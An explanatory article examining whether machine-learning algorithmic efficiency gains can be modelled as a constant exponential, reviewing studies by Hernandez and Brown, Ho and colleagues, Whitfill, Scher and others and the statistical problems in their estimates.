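# Can algorithmic efficiency gains in machine learning be modelled as a steady exponential?

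## What algorithmic efficiency is, and the claim that it grows at a constant rate

Algorithmic efficiency, in machine learning, is how little training computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Developers have made AI systems more capable partly by buying more and faster chips, and partly by finding methods that get better results from the same amount of computation. To express the contribution of better methods as a single number, many forecasters assume that the computation needed for a given result falls by the same factor every year, often about three. Over a decade that factor compounds to tens of thousands, so long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether the rate is constant.

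### The basic terms

Training a neural network means using many examples to adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Training computation* is the total for the whole run. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its *loss*, which is how badly, on average, it predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. A *scaling law* is an empirical formula for how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computation. Each further tenfold increase typically lowers the loss by less than the one before.

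Most current language models are trained in two stages. *Pretraining* is the long run in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of text. *Post-training* then shapes the model, for instance by training it further on selected examples or by rewarding correct answers. The best-known efficiency figures are for pretraining.

Two model designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, come up often in this subject. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one item at a time, keeping a running summary as it goes. It was a leading design for language models until about 2017. Researchers at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. It processes a whole passage in parallel and lets each item draw directly on the others. Nearly all large language models since then have been Transformers.

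A ten per cent gain in accuracy on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten per cent improvement in predicting text. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting both into training computation, and called the result the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain performance with a new technique, and would need an estimated computation C′ to reach the same performance without it, the gain is C′/C.

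Suppose an LSTM needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a Transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM is 5 at that loss, but it may differ at a much lower loss, which takes far more computation to reach. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by writing the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old method with computation C. This function need not be constant, so anyone who quotes a single multiplier has either picked one value of C or assumed that the gain is the same at every C.

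*Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a specified older method, called the reference algorithm. If the gain of 5 holds at larger scale, a Transformer run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²² FLOP relative to the LSTM, because an LSTM would need that much to match it. Relative to an identical Transformer, its effective compute is 10²² FLOP. A 2020 OpenAI post compared the idea to adjusting money for inflation, because a given amount of computation achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

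### Halving times and yearly factors

Authors report the pace of progress in two ways. Some give a halving time, the time in which the computation needed for fixed performance falls by half. Others give a yearly factor. If the halving time is h months, a year contains 12/h halvings, and the yearly factor is

g = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of 16 months gives an efficiency gain of 2^0.75, or 1.68×, a year. A halving time of 8 months gives 2^1.5, or 2.83×, a year, which forecasters usually round to three. Over ten years, the slower rate compounds to a factor of about 180 and the faster one to about 33,000.

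A few papers use the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of g, which can be mistaken for a yearly percentage increase. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts a halving time of 8.4 months into a rate of 0.99 per year, which corresponds to a factor of 2.7 a year, not growth of 99 per cent.

### How the exponential claim arose

Computer scientists have long compared algorithms by their efficiency. One sorting method is more efficient than another if the number of steps it needs grows more slowly with the length of the list, and mathematicians can often prove that this is so. Neural networks are harder to compare this way because nobody can derive in advance how many training steps a given accuracy will take. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, instead fixed a target and measured what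 later methods needed to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation it took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. They trained open-source versions of later designs with little tuning and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. AlexNet itself needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days (one teraflop/s-day is a trillion operations a second for a day). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 0.069, which is 44 times less. From this, they estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have given a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

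Only six designs, including AlexNet, held the record in turn, and the gains were uneven. The dates and factors in OpenAI's post imply a halving time of about 13 months up to GoogLeNet in September 2014, 23 months from there to MobileNet in April 2017, and 13 months again up to EfficientNet in May 2019. A straight line through so few points is a reasonable summary of seven years of work on one task, but a weak basis for a law. The total gain also depends on choices in the method. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30× instead of 44× if its developers had stopped there. Smoothing the later models' learning schedules often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

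On other tasks the pair found faster progress over shorter periods. A Transformer matched a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less computation, and AlphaZero, a game-playing system, matched its predecessor at Go with 8 times less after about a year. The pair also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency on the AlexNet target, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Many forecasters have since done the same, though the pair marked this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. They left open whether AI had an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law and declined to predict whether the trend would last, but said a slowdown would mean gains of only about 2× every five years.

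Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended the measurement to later vision models. They collected published ImageNet results, building on an earlier dataset of 124 models, rather than retraining old systems. They then fitted a statistical model in which accuracy depends on computation, data and year of publication, with the year standing in for better algorithms. They found that the computation needed for fixed performance halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of roughly 2.5× per year, with an interval of about 1.4× to 10×.

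Part of the gap between the halving times of nine and sixteen months comes from the choice of target. An old method can reach an easy target with enough extra computation, so later methods look only modestly better. A hard target may be almost unreachable for the old method, however much computation it uses. The halving time therefore depends on the target as well as the period. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model, it is 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% and 0.67 months for 88%.

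They would have preferred to estimate each year's progress separately, but they had too few models, most of them from the later years, so they assumed a constant rate. They wrote in an appendix that readers should not conclude that the pace of innovation "has actually been constant".

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a halving time of roughly eight months. Several of them worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They too modelled progress as a "constant exponential trend". In both statistical studies, the researchers therefore assumed that the headline rate was constant and used the data to estimate its size.

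Later work commonly uses this constant rate as an input. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says algorithmic efficiency has improved exponentially over the last decade. It multiplies annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year.

### Training computation, training cost and running cost

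People use "algorithmic efficiency" and "algorithmic progress" to refer to at least three quantities: the computation needed to train a model to a given performance, the money needed to train it, and the cost of running it afterwards. These can change at very different rates.

Hernandez and Brown report that the number of operations needed to reach a harder ImageNet target, the accuracy of the 2015 model ResNet-50, fell tenfold in about four years. On the same target, entrants in DawnBench, a public contest in fast and cheap training, cut the cost 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. The fall in cost reflects better algorithms, but also better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher *utilisation*, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. Hernandez and Brown's operation count reflects only the better algorithms. It excludes gains from higher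 utilisation and from lower-precision arithmetic, which makes each operation faster without reducing the number of operations.

The compute needed to run a trained model, called *inference* compute, is separate from the compute needed to train it. In image recognition, the two happened to fall at a similar pace: ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with an 18-fold gain in inference efficiency after five years, a doubling time of 15 months. There is no general reason to expect this, because a developer can use more compute to train a small model so that it needs less to run. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) reports the 16-month figure for training alongside a more than 280-fold fall over two years in the cost of inference at one level of language-model performance, and warns that the two are not directly comparable.

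Training efficiency and inference efficiency are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a model as more efficient than another if it needs less training *or* inference compute for the same performance, and gives a single range for the improvement, 2 to 6× a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares three estimates of the halving time. Epoch AI's estimate of 8 months and that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of 6 months both concern training. The third, 7½ months, concerns inference. Byrnes thinks it has a different explanation altogether, so its similarity to the training estimates may not confirm them.

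Better training data also lowers the computation needed for a given result. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho (2026) counts algorithms and data together as "AI software progress". He thinks the usual term, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer for what he and others have measured.

### What a steady exponential assumes

Written as an equation, the steady exponential is short. If C is the training computation of a run and t the number of years since some reference date, then

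effective compute = C × g^t

with g fixed. The equation contains three assumptions, and each can fail without the others.

One assumption of the constant-rate model is that a gain is worth the same at every scale. The factor g^t multiplies the computation C equally whether C is for a student's experiment or the largest run in the world. On a graph of performance against computation (on a logarithmic axis), each new method shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope. Ho draws it this way in his essay but says that the picture is oversimplified. If a new method also makes the curve steeper, its gain grows with the size of the run, and a rate measured on ever larger runs will overstate what small runs have gained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the standard estimates to the way economists infer productivity. The estimates attribute to algorithms all the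 improvement that growth in computation doesn't explain, even where part of it depends on the scaling itself.

A steady exponential also assumes that gains, large and small, will keep averaging out to the same yearly factor as in the past. The evidence from older fields of computing is mixed. Hernandez and Brown reproduce a benchmark of mixed-integer programming, a family of planning and scheduling problems, on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson in which around half of all algorithm families improved little or not at all.

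The equation also has time as its only driver, with no term for the number of researchers, money or the computation available for experiments. Ho concedes that an earlier paper of his treated progress this way, which implied that every laboratory has equally good software on any given date. He calls that implication clearly false. Hernandez and Brown had noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought it likely that growing investment was important in sustaining the pace. Training budgets also grew over those years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.1× a year for notable models, and suggest that this growth, more than the passing of time, may account for most of the measured gains. While spending and computation both keep rising over time, a rate per year fits the record about as well as any alternative. If spending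 levelled off, the equation could be distinguished from those alternatives, because it predicts that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate.

Byrnes's *ceiling argument* is that changes making a given training method run faster or more cheaply on given chips, without altering what the model learns, cannot sustain exponential growth. They can only add up to a limited gain, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak rate. If such changes make up much of the reported progress, and fundamental improvements in learning methods are as rare as Byrnes believes, a constant rate estimated from the past decade is a poor guide to the next one.

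## Fitting one rate of progress to many language models

Many forecasts take their factor of three from the language-model study by Ho and colleagues. How reliable that figure is depends on the form of the equation they fitted and on whether the data can separate the effects of better algorithms from those of bigger training runs.

### The models in the sample

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models, most of them from about 200 published papers and 25 from their own tests. They measured performance by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The models were tested on three standard collections of English text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both taken from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank. For about 231 models they also had the publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training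 set, all of which are inputs to the equation. A little under half of these models were Transformers, and most of the rest were recurrent networks such as the LSTM.

Some papers report many closely related models (one contributed 14), so the main analysis keeps at most three from each paper. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model, and models that look up text while running, because they expected both kinds to scale differently.

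The sample has little data from before 2017, and the papers did not all measure perplexity in the same way. For example, splitting words into smaller pieces can alone lower an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. In the fitted equation, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change could look like three years of progress. Ho and colleagues accept that changes in how words are split may exaggerate the gains around the time of the first GPT models, but they think such inconsistencies are too small to explain the whole trend.

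### From a scaling law to a halving time

They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model that came with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training set. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below. The other two terms are the errors from having too few parameters and too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.

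To bring in algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

effective N = N × e^(pt)
effective D = D × e^(qt)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are fixed rates. A model from 2023 with a billion parameters therefore counts as larger than a model from 2015 with a billion parameters. Since training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q when N and D stay fixed. This gives

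halving time = ln 2 / (p + q)

The published coefficients are p = 0.06 and q = 0.90 a year. They sum to 0.96, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.96 = 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the data and reported a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's abstract rounds these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. The unrounded median is equivalent to a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

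The fit estimates the sum of the two yearly coefficients much more precisely than either one alone. Neither coefficient differs significantly from zero by itself, but when one is high the other is low, so the total stays positive. The fit therefore gives little guidance on whether developers learned to make better use of parameters or of data. Ho later said that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split. The equation also cannot show whether an improvement came from an algorithm that learns more from the same text or from a better choice of text.

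In his Epoch AI essay of February 2026, Ho kept the central estimate of 3× a year but gave a much wider interval, 1.5× to 64×. These limits correspond to halving times of about 20 months and 2 months. He attributes the change to updated data, and adds that a bug in the original code had made little difference. Over ten years, the lower limit compounds to a gain of about 58× and the upper limit to more than a billion billion.

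### How they chose the equation

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the equation, each with six settings of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, which makes 90 in all. For each one, they left out a single language model, fitted the equation to the others, predicted the missing loss, and then repeated this for every model in the sample. They fitted a few further versions for comparison. The best average error for six of these versions was:

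| Version of the equation | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|
| A separate rate of progress for each text collection | 0.0485 |
| One constant rate (the version they chose) | 0.0486 |
| A constant rate, plus exponents that change over time | 0.0486 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No algorithmic progress | 0.0631 |
| Total computation in place of N and D | 0.7205 |

The equation without algorithmic progress predicts clearly worse, which is good evidence that there was some progress. The evidence for a single constant rate is weaker, because two more flexible versions predict equally well. Ho and colleagues preferred the constant rate partly because it uses fewer parameters than the version with separate rates and gives one number that is easy to interpret. In the version that also lets the exponents change, the fitted changes were very small.

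Fitting the equation to total computation alone gave halving times of one to five months. The researchers rejected these estimates because such an equation treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ tokens of training data as equal to one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

Other choices changed the estimate less. Pooling the ten best combinations gave a median of 7.8 months, though with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Allowing for differences in vocabulary gave 8.0 months, and adding a floor to the loss gave 8.8. The largest shift came from different ways of counting data that a model trains on more than once. Counting every pass, and dropping the roughly 90 models for which the number of passes was unknown, gave 3.5 months. Assuming a single pass for those models instead gave 9.1.

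They also tested whether the rate of progress changed by estimating separate halving times before and after a cutoff year. Progress looked much faster after the cutoff when it was set at the start of 2017, but only marginally faster for most other cutoffs. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but warned that the sample was too small to rule out a weaker one, so the test gives only weak support for a constant rate.

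### Which years the 22,000-fold gain covers

This study is also the source of the widely quoted claim that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues attach the figure to the years 2012 to 2023, but that period is too long if efficiency doubles every eight months, or grows 2.83× a year. A factor of 22,000 is 14.4 doublings, which would take about 9.6 years at that rate. Eleven years would give a factor of about 93,000.

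The original paper's figure of 22,000 covers 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues began in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training computation dates from that year. They used the pooled halving time of 7.8 months, which gives a 22,000-fold gain in 9.4 years. The same gain over eleven years would imply a slower rate of 2.5× a year.

The total gain is also far less certain than the yearly rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months gives about a 190-fold gain, while one of 4.5 months gives about a 17-million-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive and report that they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in the data. Caution is warranted partly because some methods help large training runs more than small ones, and the chosen equation leaves this out.

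### When time and computation rise together

Developers found better methods during the same years in which they greatly increased the computation they used. As Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the study, this makes the two contributions hard to separate. A simplified equation shows why:

ln L = constant − b × ln C − g × t

Here b measures the benefit of more computation C, and g measures the yearly benefit of better algorithms. A year of algorithmic progress lowers the loss as much as raising ln C by g/b, so efficiency grows at a rate of g/b per year.

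Suppose that computation had grown by the same factor every year, so that ln C rose by k annually. The loss would then have fallen by bk + g a year, and one could estimate this sum from the data but not b and g separately. If computation grew fourfold a year, k would be about 1.4. A total decline of 0.10 a year could then mean b = 0.05 and g = 0.03, which imply an efficiency gain of 1.8× a year. But b = 0.03 and g = 0.058, which imply a gain of 6.9×, would fit the data equally well.

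Real samples are less extreme, because developers train large and small models in the same year. In an ordinary regression, a correlation of r between publication date and ln C multiplies the variance of the estimated time coefficient by 1/(1 − r²). An illustrative correlation of 0.9 would multiply the variance by 5.3 and the standard error by 2.3. With that correlation, 231 models would give about as precise an estimate as 44 models in which date and computation were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.99 would multiply the variance by about 50.

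The estimated rate is the ratio g/b. If chance makes computation look too useful in a particular sample, it also makes time look too unimportant, so the estimate of b is too high and the estimate of g is too low. Both errors lower the estimated rate.

### Differences between laboratories

Comparing large and small models from the same year can separate the effect of computation from the effect of time, but only if the models are otherwise alike. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are not alike. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and the data of Ho and colleagues do not record the difference. Laboratories also decide how much computation to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. The size of a training run may therefore be correlated with the unrecorded quality of the method.

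To work out the consequences, Whitfill simplifies the scaling law to its data term. The true relationship is then

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

where β_year is the yearly benefit of better algorithms and ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of, or behind, the average for that year. The true rate of progress is r = β_year/β. Ho and colleagues' equation has no ε. If ε and D are correlated, the regression attributes part of the effect of good methods to the size of the training set.

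Two further quantities give the size of the error. Let m be the yearly growth in ln D. Let κ be the covariance of ln D with ε, divided by the variance that remains in ln D after removing its trend over time. In a large sample, Whitfill's results amount to

estimated β = β(1 + κ)
estimated β_year = β_year − βκm

and dividing the second by the first gives

estimated rate = (r − κm) / (1 + κ)

If laboratories with more data also have better methods, perhaps because good data engineering and good algorithms go together, then κ is positive. The fit then overstates how useful data is, and attributes too much of the past improvement to larger training sets and too little to algorithms. This lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so the estimated rate is too low.

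Laboratories with better methods might instead use less data. Whitfill imagines two companies competing to release the leading model. One has methods good enough to win with a modest training set, so it has no reason to use a larger one. In this case κ is negative. As long as it stays above −1, both changes reverse and the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and says the sign of κ is hard to know.

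He then simulated the bias using the actual dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true growth rate of data efficiency at 0.45 a year, or 1.57×, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level of correlation between data and method quality. The regression returned a rate of 0.165, or 1.18× a year, when the correlation was 0.5, and 0.93, or 2.5×, when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously. A larger sample would not remove the bias, and the published confidence intervals do not account for it.

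Whitfill cites controlled experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed. These put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. Because the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, he suggests as a first pass that the study may overstate that rate by a factor of nine. Dividing the growth rate, rather than the yearly factor, by nine would reduce an efficiency gain of 2.83× a year to about 1.12× and lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years.

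Selection bias probably cannot explain all of that gap. For a true β of 0.37 to produce an estimate of 0.04, κ would have to be −0.89. Whitfill's equation for β_year would then give a true value of 0.036 − 0.33m, which is negative if training sets grow by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that over the period, as developers moved from small benchmark collections to large amounts of web text. A κ of −0.89 would therefore imply that algorithms got worse, which hardly anyone believes.

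Whitfill says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One, which Ho and colleagues had already noted, is that about 80% of their models with known computation lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents look similar. The floor E may also matter, because the experiments include one, and subtracting it makes the remaining loss shrink faster, which raises the exponent. When Ho and colleagues added a floor to their equation, the exponents hardly changed, but the fitted floor was close to zero, so this is weak evidence that a floor doesn't matter.

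In his Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that growth could be as much as nine times slower than his paper had estimated. He still thinks there is a decent case for gains of "several times per year", because estimates from different methods all show fast progress and individual comparisons agree. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, used about the same training computation as GPT-3 from 2020 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training and better data, is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

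The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks, because the studies may share a bias. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16× to 60× a year by following the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability. But these estimates also come from models that laboratories chose to build, and Whitfill's objection applies to almost all such estimates.

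Whitfill proposes two remedies. Researchers could assign computation or algorithms at random in experiments, or look for events that changed a laboratory's computation without affecting its methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) applies a partial remedy by giving each company its own term in the regression. This accounts for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company that saves its largest training run for its best method.

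### An estimate from the length of tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid part of the problem by measuring the benefit of computation separately. They start from the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a person would need. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

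If γ is the rise in the logarithm of the time horizon for each unit rise in the logarithm of computation, then

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / γ) − growth of computation

To find γ, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same training methods, so differences between laboratories cannot distort the comparison. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well. After adjusting for how each model divided its computation between parameters and data, they estimated γ at about 0.454.

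In round numbers, doubling every seven months is a growth rate of 1.19 a year, which divided by 0.454 gives 2.62. If training computation grows by 4.1× a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues cite, its growth rate is 1.41. Subtracting that from 2.62 leaves 1.21 for algorithms, or about 3.3× a year. Using models for which they had both measurements, Whitfill and colleagues obtained 1.265, or 3.5×, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. Ho's essay lists the result as 3×, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

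The estimated rate is very sensitive to γ. In the rounded example, it would be 2.1× a year with a γ of 0.55 and 7.3× with a γ of 0.35. The estimate of γ uses only two model families, and for one of them, Qwen, the researchers inferred the time horizons from other benchmarks. The slope also seemed to flatten for the largest models. The result is useful because it includes some post-training gains and comes from a different measure of performance, but its interval is too wide to determine whether the rate is closer to 2× or 10× a year.

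Whitfill and colleagues also model what causes efficiency to grow, rather than treating it as a function of time alone. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and the growth rate of efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental computation. On this account, efficiency has grown steadily because computation has, and if computation grew at half the rate, efficiency would too. The model assumes that computation, not the number of researchers, limits progress, so AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips could not cause a surge. When Whitfill and colleagues also allowed for human researchers, halving the growth of computation still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler version. Applied to OpenAI's projected spending, their model moves the predicted date of a one-month time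 horizon from 2029 to 2033.

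## Tracking the least computation that reaches a given capability

Much of the dispute over the 3× figure concerns the equation behind it. A second method needs no equation for how performance depends on computation. A researcher picks a level of capability, such as a score of 40 on some test, and lists the models that reached it in order of release. The researcher then keeps only the record-setters, the models that reached the level with less training computation than any model before them, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their computation over time. If F is the record at time t, in years, then

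log₁₀ F = constant − s × t

and efficiency at that level grows by a factor of 10^s a year. Suppose the first model to score 40 took 10²⁵ FLOP, and the record fell to 10²⁴ after one year and 10²³ after two. Then s is 1 and the gain is 10× a year.

The method fits a separate line for each level of capability, so the rate can differ between levels. However, it needs a score, a release date and the training computation for every model, and few models set a record.

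### Scher's estimates

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the method in December 2025. He took training computation from Epoch AI's database, correcting a few entries, and capability from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten widely used benchmarks. His data start with GPT-4 in March 2023 and end in September 2025, and his main analysis leaves out models whose computation Epoch AI could only guess at. He fitted one line for every fifth point on the index:

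| Index score at or above | Models | Record-setters | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6× |

The median slope gives 16× a year, a halving time of about three months. Scher also averaged the slopes after weighting each threshold by how much he trusted it, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above. The weighted average is 57×, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving time of two months. Much of the difference between the two results comes from the threshold of 45, without which the same weights give about 25×.

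Other ways of filtering the data mostly gave between 10× and 100×. Using only the most reliable computation figures, for example, gave a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×. Scher adjusts the method's output in light of other studies and expects about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. Early models all score near zero on a hard test, and recent models all score near 100% on an easy one. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a single difficulty D, so that

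score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took several tests link those tests together, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same one. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

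The main estimate of efficiency uses a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is training computation, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

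Only twelve models determine k in this calculation. Llama and Llama 2 imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, whose k is just 0.12, implies 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50× a year. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

They also tried Scher's method, which they call direct observation, on overlapping bands of capability 0.3 units wide. The median estimate was 10× a year, and the estimates ranged from 2× to 400×. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 lowered the estimate from 300× to 10×.

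A third approach, an ordinary regression of capability on computation and release date, gave a gain of 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. But computation and time rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the researchers instead estimated k from all models and ignored the date, k included some of the benefit of better algorithms, and the gain fell to 2.7×. The same scores can therefore give a gain of anywhere from about 3× to 20×, depending on how one estimates the benefit of computation.

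### Why the slopes are unstable

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two points gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Ho and colleagues use the case to warn against treating a fivefold difference between two companies as a fivefold improvement in the field's knowledge in one month.

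Scher's row for a score of 45 contains a similar pair. It begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used roughly a tenth of the computation. Without Grok 3, the slope still exceeds 1,000× a year, so that model alone doesn't explain the result. Scher repeated this test by removing each record-setter in turn. In the row for a score of 10, which has only three, the slope ranged from 1.15× to about ten million times a year depending on which one he removed. Most rows with more points were steadier, and the lowest slopes were often still high, so he doubts that outliers explain the fast overall rate.

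Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, first objected that Scher's results depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher reran the analysis without either and obtained 16× and 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still regards the method as unreliable because its results vary so widely with choices that should matter little, but he agrees with Scher that 3× is too low for this kind of progress. Each then forecast the least computation a model would need to score 65 by 29 September 2026, starting from a DeepSeek model that had used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. Scher's forecast implied a 20-fold fall and Shah's a 13-fold one, and their main disagreement was over what the number measures.

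Errors in the data also tend to push the record down. If someone underestimates a model's computation, that model may wrongly set the record, whereas an overestimate usually has no effect. More models come out each year, and the lowest of fifty noisy estimates tends to be lower than the lowest of five, even if algorithms haven't improved. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had the wrong computation for a few models.

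Many companies don't disclose their training computation, so the data omit some of the models that reached a given capability with the least computation. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the index, although weaker models, probably trained with less computation, had already passed at least the lowest of these scores. Starting the line at GPT-4 therefore makes the later fall look too steep. Omitting an unusually efficient recent model makes the fall look too shallow.

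Distillation makes it unclear how much computation to count. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a small model of similar ability with 10²³. The method records a hundredfold gain, although the small model could not have existed without the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded models they suspected were distilled, but companies often don't disclose this. Including the suspected models changed the main estimate only slightly, to 5×. Scher keeps distilled models in, because developers who want to match an existing model will normally be able to learn from it.

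Developers can also train for the benchmarks themselves, which raises scores more than general ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading companies had reported results with those for which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, it is equivalent to doubling training computation when k is 0.168. That would matter a good deal when comparing models released a few months apart, but much less over several years.

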